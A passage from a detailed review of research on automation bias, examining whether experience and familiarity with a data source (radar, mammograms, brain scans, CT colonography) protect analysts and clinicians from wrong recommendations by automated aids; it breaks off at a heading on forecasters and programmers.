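Checking a label takes longer on an unfamiliar image, as novices' slow searches in Matzen and colleagues' study suggest, and it catches fewer of the aid's errors. In the examples above, an analyst looking at photographs disagrees with the aid on 28 of 100 images, and the aid is wrong on 17 of those. With radar images, she disagrees with an equally good aid on 44 of 100, and it is wrong on only 12 of those. Nearly three quarters of her objections to the radar labels would be false alarms, so she might understandably stop looking for errors.

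Thorough checking takes a lot of effort, even for people who know a sensor well. In *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues gave six problems to each of ten analysts who worked with spectral sensors, which identify materials by the wavelengths of light they absorb. Each problem came with a suggested conclusion, for instance that a chemical plant was leaking ethylene glycol into the water. Three of the six conclusions were false. Half of the analysts worked as they liked. The others filled in a template with other possible causes for each piece of evidence, such as a similar chemical, the remains of an earlier spill or a faulty sensor.

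Analysts with the template accepted 2 of 15 false conclusions, compared with 7 of 15 for those without it. But the template raised the average time per problem from 19 minutes to 31. Nobody knew in advance which problems needed the effort, so the group spent the extra time on all 30, a total of six hours, or 72 minutes for each false conclusion avoided. A newcomer would probably spend more time and gain less, because listing other causes for a bright speck in a radar image requires knowing what else produces bright specks.

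The suggested conclusions in this experiment did not come from an aid, but there is some evidence that people also follow aids to save effort. Spain describes a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people judged three legal cases using a lawyer's notes, which were always right, and a computer system, which was always wrong. Many followed the computer, and they put in less mental effort than those who relied on the notes. In Patton's third experiment, how hard people felt they were working also influenced their use of the aid.

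An analyst with 200 images to finish may be right to skip a check that takes several minutes and rarely changes the answer. But although she benefits from the time saved, someone else usually suffers the consequences of a wrong label.

### Errors that nobody notices

An analyst can correct her trust in an aid only if she notices its errors. When nobody tells her the right answers, one of her few clues is how often the aid agrees with her, which in the two-option task is

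agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the aid's accuracy drops from 80% to 55%, an analyst who is right on 87% of photographs will see her agreement with it fall from 72% to 54%, which she would almost certainly notice over a few hundred images. If she is right on only 60% of radar images, agreement will fall from 56% to 51%. Chance alone typically moves the rate by about five points in a batch of 100 images, so she is unlikely to notice the change. If the weakened aid also shares her mistakes, as in the earlier example, agreement will rise to 75%, and the aid will seem to have improved.

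People may also notice a bad result but wrongly blame themselves for it. Chong and colleagues found that their chess players often did this, lost confidence, and so kept relying on an AI that was performing poorly. This seems especially likely with an unfamiliar data source, because beginners expect to make mistakes, but the experimenters did not test that.

Obvious errors make people less likely to defer to an aid. According to Spain, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that people lost more trust when an aid failed at something they found easy than when it failed at something hard. An analyst will remember an aid labeling a bus in a photograph as a "tank", but may not recognize the same mistake on a radar image.

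### Noisy images and unfamiliar ones

Spain's own experiment used simulated radar images with moderate or heavy visual noise. He varied the quality of the images but not the students' familiarity with them. Students saw each image for one second and had to say whether it contained an enemy target. Enemy soldiers and vehicles faced left and friendly ones faced right, so the task required no knowledge of radar. On most trials, an aid then displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures matched how often a target was present.

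Half of the aided students read that their aid, "Super Contrast Detector", came from a leading military research firm and set the standard for such systems. The others read that theirs came from a small technical college and did not meet the standard. The two aids performed identically.

With heavy noise, students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 82% of the images when the aid displayed 75%, and on 64% when it displayed 50%. Spain treats 75% and 50% as the ideal rates and concludes that the students complied too much. That benchmark is doubtful, because a student who can see nothing in the images rated 75% will be right 62.5% of the time if she reports a target on a random 75% of them, but 75% of the time if she reports a target on all of them. By that standard, 82% is too low. When the aid displayed 50%, a student who could see nothing would be right half the time however often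 she reported a target.

The effect of the aids' descriptions is better evidence of bias, because it had nothing to do with the aids' accuracy. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a smaller experiment with 41 students, found that the description affected compliance only on the noisier images. When the aid displayed 50%, students reported about 16 targets in 24 noisy images with the "expert" aid and about 13 with the "novice" one. People who could not judge the image seem to have relied on the aid's reputation.

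However, noise did not make students more likely to report a false alarm because of the aid. In the smaller experiment, students shown noisy images without a target reported one 57% of the time when they had no aid and 81% of the time when the aid displayed 75%, an increase of 24 points. On clearer images without a target, the rate rose from 36% to 63%, an increase of 27 points.

Spain's larger experiment gives some support to the idea that people keep trusting an aid when they don't notice its errors. Students trusted the aid slightly less on noisy images than on clearer ones (2.63 against 2.78 on a five-point scale), but their trust fell over time mainly on the clearer ones. When the aid displayed 75% on clearer images, the share on which students reported a target fell from 74% at the start to 63% at the end. Students had feedback after every answer, so they could have worked out the aid's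 errors on noisy images too. Seeing an error may reduce trust more than being able to deduce it. The loss of trust was a mistake, because the aid's ratings were as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

These results on noisy images apply only partly to unfamiliar ones, because practice cannot restore what noise removes. Everyone can also see noise, while a beginner with radar may not realise how much she is missing. Heavy noise will usually make the task harder for the aid too, but an analyst's inexperience with radar does not affect an aid trained on it. An analyst who accepts a wrong label on a readable radar image could have asked a colleague who knows radar or learned to read the image herself, but neither would have helped with a hopelessly noisy image.

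### Confirming a first guess

The risk is different with familiar data. A reader who recognises a vehicle at a glance has an answer before she considers the aid's, and may then look mainly for support for her own. With photographs, Zelnio and Fendley's participants mostly used the aid to check their own answers, which is a good habit as long as people change their answer when the check contradicts it.

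People often do not defer to an aid. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already made their own judgment were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made an error. But when they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, they felt no more confident than when they made an error. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people who were sure of their first answer rejected 72% of the correct predictions that contradicted it.

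Lehner and colleagues' results also show that people who know a sensor can still test a conclusion unevenly. Without the template, the analysts accepted 7 of 15 false conclusions but rejected only 3 of 15 true ones. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that favours the hypothesis they are focused on and give it too much weight. They acknowledge that some of the errors may have been caution, because missing a chemical leak is worse than investigating a false alarm. The exact rates are also uncertain because each group had only five analysts.

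The experiment shows that a suggestion can influence experienced analysts reading familiar data, rather than that people cling to their own guesses, because the analysts had not come up with these conclusions themselves. An aid's label could influence them in the same way if they see it before forming an opinion. If they see it afterwards, they already have their own answer to weigh against it.

Rejecting a good aid can reduce accuracy more than following a bad one. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students with the 90% accurate aid and no feedback during the main task scored about 84%, not significantly better than the 81% they scored alone. They could have scored six points higher by copying every label the aid gave.

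## Does experience protect people from wrong recommendations?

Someone with years of practice usually has a better first answer than a beginner and more reason to keep it when an automated aid disagrees. Experience should therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, although it may also lead them to reject correct ones. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given trainees and specialists the same cases. "Experience" in these studies usually means years of training or months of reading one kind of scan, and both build source familiarity and domain expertise at the same time.

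### Radiologists with a simulated aid

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

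| Group | Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced readers, who had five months of practice, rated an average of 2.4 of the 12 mammograms correctly. The moderately experienced readers averaged 3.0, and the very experienced, who had ten years of practice, averaged 5.5. The most experienced group therefore got about three more right than the least experienced, but still got more than half of them wrong.

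The groups differed most clearly when the aid suggested too high a category, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias towards these suggestions, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

Self-confidence may explain part of the difference. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists typically scored the aid's accuracy nine out of ten and their own ratings two out of ten. Lee and Moray's plant operators also relied more on the automation when they trusted it more than themselves.

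### The missing baseline

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask the radiologists to read the mammograms without the aid, so their results cannot show how many of the errors the wrong suggestions caused.

The published accuracies could mean either that experience protected readers from the wrong suggestions or that it didn't. If, working alone, the inexperienced readers would have rated 40% of those 12 mammograms correctly and the very experienced readers 66%, the wrong suggestions lowered each group's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. In that case, the experienced readers were more skilled but no more resistant to bad advice. If both groups would have scored 70% alone, accuracy fell by about 50 points for the inexperienced readers and 25 points for the very experienced readers, so experience halved the harm.

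Comparing each reader's accuracy on right and wrong suggestions does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with strong internal validity partly because of this comparison, but each radiologist saw the right and wrong suggestions beside different mammograms, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. Right suggestions also raise accuracy, so the fall from about 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

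Another mammography experiment shows that aided results can mislead when they aren't compared with unaided ones. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham asked ten professional screening readers to interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In 14 cases, the AI wrongly flagged something in a healthy breast. The readers had correctly cleared only 21% of these cases without the AI, and the median reader cleared 39% with it. They therefore did better with the AI on cases it got wrong, although the 39% by itself would have suggested heavy over-reliance.

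The result was the opposite for 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag. The readers interpret such images for a living, yet the median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. None of the experiments that compare levels of experience tested such omission errors as directly, so the protection they report may apply mainly to wrong labels and false alarms.

### The same scans with and without an aid

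*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared nine radiologists at three levels of experience: three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Each searched the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI and once without. On half of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

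When the residents worked without the AI, 19 of their 30 ratings of the places it had wrongly marked were "certainly not present". When they could see the AI's marks, only 7 were. The number of these ratings from the qualified radiologists fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the number from the neuroradiologists was 19 both with and without the AI. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these false alarms with the AI, up from 9 without it.

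The three groups rated these places almost identically when they worked alone and differed only when they used the AI. Without the AI, however, the residents found 69% of the real aneurysms and the neuroradiologists found 94%. Some of the residents' "certainly not present" ratings may therefore have come from overlooking a feature that a neuroradiologist would have noticed and correctly dismissed.

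The residents also had the most to gain from the aid. With it, each of the three residents found all twelve aneurysms, for a total of 36 detections, 11 more than before. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few scans this drop could be due to chance. Whether they relied on the AI too much depends on how bad a missed aneurysm is compared with an unnecessary scan. The neuroradiologists found about as many aneurysms as before, but they finished reading each scan about 36 seconds sooner without accepting more false alarms.

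Experience may help specialists recognize a wrong recommendation without stopping them from acting on it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm, so a patient could still be sent for an unnecessary scan.

The difference between beginners and specialists was smaller in an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave 200 mammograms to six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, so that the errors were plausible. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own judgment, the least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the wrong ones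 and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%. The reported totals imply 60 decisions for each pair, so the difference is 25 decisions against 18, which is small enough that one unusually trusting radiologist could have produced it.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, students' accuracy fell by 9.6% when the AI was wrong, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted AI less, but they were probably older, and people who grew up with more automated help may trust it more whatever their skill. Differences between students and professionals can therefore reflect attitudes to technology as well as skill.

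### Cases described in words

Some of the protection seems to come from domain expertise alone. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases as written reports without images. Each report included an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

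Every case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and the researchers assigned the versions at random. Using the same cases for both avoids the problem of harder mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. With a wrong estimate, the share of cases in which early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For advanced residents, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

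The residents saw no images, so the advanced residents could not have done better because they were more skilled at reading them. They must have known more about breast disease or had more practice with written reports. Their knowledge mattered most when the AI gave a cancer too low a risk. In those cases, early-stage residents chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was sound. Advanced residents chose correctly 96% of the time when the estimate was too low and 88% when it was sound.

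However, the AI's errors in this experiment were large, with wrong estimates differing from sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Advanced residents typically gave the wrong estimates a confidence rating of 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, while early-stage residents typically gave them 3. In Milan, where the AI was wrong by only one category, the most experienced radiologists still followed almost a third of the errors. Experience may therefore protect people much less against plausible errors than against gross ones, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

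Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an even sharper contrast on written cases. They asked 21 clinicians, ten of whom had not yet completed their medical training, to read four children's medical records each and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, an aid suggested a diagnosis and underlined sentences that described relevant behaviour.

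| | Aid wrong | Aid right | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0 of 4 correct (0%) | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Trained clinicians | 4 of 6 correct (66.67%) | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |

The 0% is based on only four decisions. Across both groups, clinicians made ten decisions with a wrong suggestion and got four right, all of them among the trained clinicians' six decisions. If training made no difference, this split would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong suggestions (p = 0.031), but their test treats each clinician's two aided decisions as if they came from different people.

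The aid was wrong about only two children, and the record of one of them, "River", included a sentence saying that River had autism, which the researchers had failed to delete. The aid suggested that River did not have autism, and both trainees who saw its suggestion made the wrong decision, as did two of four trained clinicians. Without the aid, three of four trainees got River right and both trained clinicians got River wrong, so the errors made with the aid aren't strong evidence of over-reliance, even though the answer was in the notes. The groups are too small, and their results vary too much, to estimate how strongly training protects people from wrong recommendations.

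The same caution applies to the experiment in *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025), which compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children. It used two versions of an aid. The more automated version recommended one diagnosis and treatment and explained why. The less automated version let users propose several possibilities and gave feedback on each. Both versions included some wrong information.

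The results do not establish the abstract's claim that only novices tended to over-rely on the less automated version. That pattern would be surprising, because designers hope that such aids make people think for themselves. On the cases with wrong information, the change of version affected students and physicians differently by a medium-sized amount, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.211). With groups this small, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real effect of that size. De Vries and colleagues say that the data supported none of their hypotheses.

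Their suggested explanation is still worth testing. A student who does not know which diagnoses are plausible may propose a poor one and then take the aid's feedback as support for it. De Vries and colleagues cite earlier research on X-ray screening of cabin baggage, in which experts seemed to use an aid to confirm their own hypotheses while novices based their decisions on it. Zelnio and Fendley's participants showed much the same difference in how they used an aid with photographs and with radar.

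### People who say a task is familiar

Familiarity looks quite different when people report it themselves. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) recruited 529 people online to play a game about splitting a restaurant bill. In each round, the player and two simulated companions ordered either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster and split the cost equally. Lobster always earned the player more points in a single round, but the companions tended to copy the player's previous order, so choosing the hotdog could earn more points over several rounds. An aid called the Dining Guru recommended an order to anyone who moved the mouse over it.

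Before playing, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind. Those who reported more familiarity later said they trusted the Dining Guru more, but they followed its advice less often. An increase of one standard deviation in reported familiarity was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in trust and a decrease of 0.29 standard deviations in how often people followed the advice. Participants with more familiarity also opened the recommendations less often, which explains part of that decrease.

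Players who ignored the most accurate version of the Dining Guru relied on it too little and would have done better to follow it. Its recommendations were right 78% of the time, while players made the best available choice in 59% of rounds on average. Even the version with the most errors was right 60% of the time.

Participants who reported more familiarity with such games scored lower on a test of their knowledge of this one and played slightly worse. Everyone took the test after a training session, answering 11 questions such as what a lobster cost and which order would pay better against certain companions. Schaffer and colleagues therefore treat the familiarity ratings as a sign of overconfidence. Actual knowledge of the game had, if anything, the opposite effect to reported familiarity, since people with higher scores kept better track of what was happening and followed the aid slightly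 more often.

Careless answering could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who agrees with every statement in a questionnaire will seem both familiar with the game and trusting of the aid, and will probably score badly on the test. Schaffer and colleagues removed people who gave identical answers throughout, but that would not catch every careless respondent. They also suggest that some participants may have exaggerated their trust out of politeness.

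The users rated their own familiarity with the task, so those who reported high familiarity may not have been practised at it. *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) summarises the finding as showing that users with high task familiarity trusted the AI more but followed it less. This summary omits the self-rating, so readers could easily mistake the finding for one about practised users. An analyst who feels familiar with radar after a short course might well ignore a good aid, but this would not tell us how a skilled radar analyst behaves.

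### When experienced people reject good advice

Actual experts also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and 74% for those who had only the usual sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why GPT-4's answers helped the physicians so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

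Experience should help people use correct recommendations as well as reject wrong ones. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* accepted fewer wrong labels than the non-tutors but also made less use of the correct ones.

How much this costs depends on how often the aid is right. Leroy and colleagues' numbers are far too small to support a conclusion about clinicians, but they make a convenient illustration. If a is the share of suggestions that are right, the two groups' expected accuracies are

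trainees = 0.6875a

trained clinicians = 0.5625a + 0.6667(1 − a)

With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the trainees would get 55% of the decisions right and the trained clinicians 58%. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the trainees would get 65% right and the clinicians 57%. The two groups would do equally well if the aid were right about 84% of the time. Above that point, the trainees would make better decisions even though they never caught an error and the clinicians caught two thirds of them, because the clinicians would also reject so much good advice.

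An expert who can tell right from wrong suggestions does not face this trade-off. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, advanced residents did better than early-stage residents with both sound and wrong estimates, so they would be ahead however accurate the aid was. The neuroradiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment also seem to have ignored the false alarms without missing more real aneurysms. But they had found nearly all the aneurysms on their own, which left the aid little chance to help. Experts will more often have to choose between their own judgment and correct advice when the aid is clearly better than they are.

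### How large is the protection?

In all the medical experiments that compared responses to wrong advice, the more experienced group did better, or at least appeared to. The size of the advantage varied enormously.

| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Fall in correct ratings | 60 points | 37 points | Right suggestions on other mammograms |
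| Kim and colleagues | Fall in "certainly not present" ratings | 40 points | 0 points | Same scans without the aid |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Fall in correct next steps | 32 points | 1 point | Right estimates for the same cases |
| Pesapane and colleagues, in AuntMinnieEurope | Wrong recommendations followed | 42% | 30% | None; share of all wrong recommendations |

The measures in these four experiments differ too much to average, but experience removed almost all of the effect in two of them and well under half of it in the other two. The size of the aid's errors could explain some of this difference, and so could the radiologists' task, since deciding that a vessel contains no aneurysm may involve less doubt than choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories.

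The practical benefit of experience also shrinks as aids become more accurate. Suppose that an aid's accuracy did not affect how often Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists rated mammograms correctly after a right suggestion or after a wrong one. With an aid that was right 70% of the time, as in the main part of the experiment, the very experienced readers would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly and the inexperienced readers about 62%. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, the gap would shrink from about ten percentage points to about four. But people who rarely see an error may become less watchful, which would make each remaining error more dangerous for both groups.

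The evidence is thinnest for the most experienced people, whom hospitals and armies would most like to rely on. In the three image-reading experiments in the table, the most experienced groups had five, three and two radiologists. All ten were reading a kind of scan they already knew well.

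## Does an expert's skill carry over to a new kind of data?

Professionals who have to read a new kind of data keep their knowledge of the subject and perhaps a general skill at searching images. It is not obvious that either would help them catch an automated aid's mistakes, and very few researchers have tested whether it does.

### Cooling towers in ordinary photographs

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studies image-recognition software that could help nuclear inspectors. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which people had to say whether a photograph contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide concrete tower with a narrow waist found at many power stations. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. A simulated aid drew a box around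 anything it identified as a cooling tower, and its output was right 80% of the time.

Novices, who took part online, did better with the aid than without it when it was right, and worse when it boxed the wrong object or missed a tower. Nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia also benefited from correct outputs, but wrong ones did not make them less accurate than they were without the aid. Gastelum and colleagues describe the expert comparison as a small case study, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

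The experiment is about domain expertise, because all the participants could read a photograph. The experts knew how to tell a cooling tower from a smokestack, and many of the novices probably did not.

Gastelum and colleagues expect that experts assessing unfamiliar technology or equipment may decide more like novices, but they did not test this. Their prediction is also about unfamiliar objects rather than unfamiliar kinds of images. To test source familiarity, they would have to show the same experts thermal or radar images of cooling towers, along with an aid that was sometimes wrong.

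The novices may also have been unsure what counted as a target. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides, notes that identifying a cooling tower "could be subjective". *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing aids in their real context, especially when the targets are vague or ill-defined. A novice might reasonably treat the aid's boxes as examples of what the researchers meant by a cooling tower. At 80% accuracy, the aid would be a fairly good guide, but novices would also learn some of its mistakes.

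Novices may have relied on the aid more than their scores show. In some photographs, the aid missed a real cooling tower and boxed another object. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this double error seemed to do less harm with cooling towers than in the team's letter-search experiments. One likely reason is that participants only had to say whether the picture contained a tower, so a novice who accepted the wrong box would have answered "yes" and been right by accident.

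Experts can also follow wrong advice in their own field. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, tested 14 Sandia specialists whose job is to decide whether documents contain classified information. The specialists read 24 short excerpts. A machine-learning aid gave a correct suggestion for half of them, a wrong one for a quarter and none for the rest. When the aid wrongly labeled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and highlighted terms in it, the specialists' accuracy was 25% lower than without a suggestion.

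A second, rule-based aid highlighted nothing, and its wrong "unclassified" labels caused no significant drop. The specialists may therefore have taken the first aid's highlighting as evidence that it had processed the excerpt correctly, though the two aids differed in other ways. In a follow-up with whole documents, seven specialists were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" label than when they correctly rejected one.

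### What radar analysts have learned to ignore

The radar-search study by Matzen and colleagues, also from Sandia, helps explain what an expert lacks when the data source is new. People searched pairs of radar images for particular kinds of change. One image in each pair showed a scene, and the other showed what had changed on the ground between radar passes. The researchers used a computer model of human vision to map which areas of each image stood out most, and compared the maps with where people looked.

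On average, the area around the target held 17% of this visual prominence. It drew 27% of novices' gaze, 42% of the radar engineers' and 57% of the professional analysts'. Novices tended to look at a target when it stood out, while analysts looked at it regardless. Across the ten pairs that contained a target, the prominence of the target area accounted for 71% of the variation in how much novices looked at it, compared with 52% for engineers and only 2% for analysts.

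Radar shadows, for example, catch the eye but are of little use for finding targets. When the researchers removed the shadows from the maps of prominent areas, the maps matched the analysts' gaze 3.3 times as well as before, but the match with the novices' gaze hardly changed. This comparison used only three analysts and three novices.

Analysts also have to know where a change would be meaningful. A wall looks the same on every pass, while vegetation seems to change constantly because its leaves and branches never line up the same way twice. In an exploratory comparison using one image, novices' gaze best matched the areas that hardly ever change, and analysts paid more attention to areas where a change would be meaningful.

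*PANTHER Grand Challenge LDRD* (McNamara, Cole and colleagues, 2016), a summary of Sandia's research on imagery analysts, describes this kind of knowledge as tacit and learned from experience. Novices search everywhere because they have no rules of thumb for separating important cues from unimportant ones. An aid's label does not supply those rules, so a photo analyst who is new to radar can look carefully at a vehicle labeled "rocket launcher" and still compare the label with the wrong part of the image.

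Technical knowledge of the sensor seems to help, but it does not seem to replace practice. The engineers presumably understood radar's distortions better than anyone, but conspicuous features still influenced where they looked far more than where the analysts looked.

### How far does search skill transfer?

Matzen and colleagues also gave the three groups tasks that had nothing to do with radar. In one, people looked for a perfect T among letters with an off-centre crossbar. The analysts were no more accurate than the novices (83.0% compared with 83.3%), but they were faster, taking 3.5 seconds per image compared with 4.7. Both analysts and engineers were faster than novices at finding a Q among Os, but not at finding an O among Qs. The groups did not differ significantly on tests of mental rotation, visual attention or spatial memory.

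Only some speed at searching carried over, and even that may not have come from the job. People who search quickly may be more likely to become radar analysts, and each group had only eight members. Matzen and colleagues point out that an earlier study of airport security screeners found almost the reverse, with screeners more accurate than novices but slower.

A faster searcher needs less time to check for targets that an aid missed. But in the letter tasks, anyone can recognise a T once they find it, whereas an analyst who finds a bright speck on a radar image still has to decide what it is. None of those tasks measured whether skill with one sensor helps with interpreting data from another.

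A study from medicine is a closer comparison, though it involved no automated aid. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* describes mammogram readers who spent one day learning to read a shortened type of breast MRI. As a group, they detected 86% of cancers and correctly cleared 86% of healthy cases, which meets the usual benchmarks for full breast MRI. Readers who had never interpreted breast MRI did significantly worse than those who had, but they improved during the test, even though nobody told them which answers were right. Much of what they knew about breast cancer evidently remained useful, and they picked up some of the skill they lacked quickly with practice.

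### Radiologists new to a type of scan

The most direct test of this question was in CT colonography, in which radiologists search CT images of the bowel for polyps, small growths that can become cancerous. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) compared 10 fully trained radiologists who had never read these scans with 16 who had read between 50 and more than 1,000. Both groups read the same 102 cases with and without a computer aid that marked possible polyps. The aid showed both groups the same marks, and the newcomers knew that some were false.

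| | Newcomers, no aid | Newcomers, with aid | Experienced, no aid | Experienced, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with polyps correctly flagged | 39.1% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 62.1% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 5.9% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.7% |
| Minutes per case | 11.2 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

The newcomers' general training in radiology did not make up for their lack of practice. Without the aid, they missed about 61% of the patients with polyps, while the experienced readers missed about 43%.

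With the aid, newcomers' false-alarm rate among healthy patients rose by 6.1 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. The experienced readers' rate rose by 2.7 points, which could be chance. The newcomers' increase was 3.4 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points smaller to 9.6 points larger, so the comparison does not establish that they were more vulnerable. The pattern is still consistent with unfamiliarity making people accept more wrong advice.

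Boone and colleagues did not report how many of the aid's false marks each group accepted, so the rise in false alarms is an indirect measure of following wrong advice. The newcomers also started with a lower false-alarm rate than the experienced readers, because they reported fewer polyps of any kind, and ended with almost the same rate.

A standard measure from signal detection theory helps to separate willingness to report a polyp from skill at telling the two groups of patients apart:

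d′ = z(share of patients with polyps flagged) − z(share of healthy patients flagged)

Here z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For newcomers, d′, calculated from the average rates, was 1.29 without the aid and 1.26 with it. For experienced readers, it was 1.53 without the aid and 1.50 with it. On these rough figures, the aid made both groups readier to flag patients, especially the newcomers, but no better at telling who had polyps.

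Being readier to flag patients can still be a good thing. Boone and colleagues combined the benefits and harms using an earlier survey, in which patients and health professionals on average valued one extra true detection as much as avoiding six false alarms. Since they assumed that a quarter of the people screened would have polyps, there are three healthy patients for every patient with polyps:

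net benefit = gain in detection − (rise in false alarms × 3 / 6)

For the newcomers, this is 14.1 − 3.05, or about 11 points, compared with about 3 for the experienced readers. If a false alarm mattered as much as a missed patient, the newcomers' result would be 14.1 − 18.3, a loss of about 4 points. The newcomers accepted more false alarms, but by the survey's values they were right to use the aid.

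The reading times are more worrying. Newcomers took 2.3 minutes less per case with the aid, while experienced readers took 0.8 minutes more. Boone and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have paid less attention to unmarked parts of the bowel, which they call "over-reliance". That habit would lead to omission errors whenever the aid missed a polyp. However, all the newcomers read the cases without the aid first and with it two months later, so some of the time saved could have come from practice. The experienced readers did the aided and unaided readings in random order.

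Another small experiment gave a different result. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, van Zelst, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested eight breast-imaging specialists on an automated ultrasound system that builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Three had 4, 4 and 20 years of experience in breast imaging but none with this system. The researchers set the detection software to make about one false mark per scan volume, or roughly three per examination, so the specialists had many chances to follow wrong advice.

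On balance, the three newcomers did not follow the aid more. One correctly cleared 73% of the women without cancer when reading alone and 74% with the aid. Another improved from 74% to 82%, and the third, who had 20 years of experience in breast imaging, fell from 51% to 43%. None of these changes was statistically significant. All three detected slightly more cancers with the aid. The five specialists who knew the system improved from an average of about 64% to 76% in clearing women without cancer. The newcomers may have missed out on this benefit, but three people are too few to tell.

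This result differs from Boone and colleagues', possibly because van Zelst and colleagues told readers to evaluate every mark and then scan the rest of the breast, which makes it harder to look only where the aid points. The aid was still better at drawing attention to a lesion than at helping readers judge it. With the aid, six of the eight readers marked a total of 11 cancers but classified them as benign, up from five cancers without it.

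The results for trainees in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a mammography study, look more like the bowel-scan result. Six residents listed as "non-trained" correctly cleared 83.6% of healthy cases alone and 77.3% with an aid, while seven "trained" residents cleared 81.8% alone and 82.3% with an aid. Scores varied widely within each group, and residents are still learning the domain as well as the images, so this is weaker evidence about established professionals.

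### Forecasters and programmers

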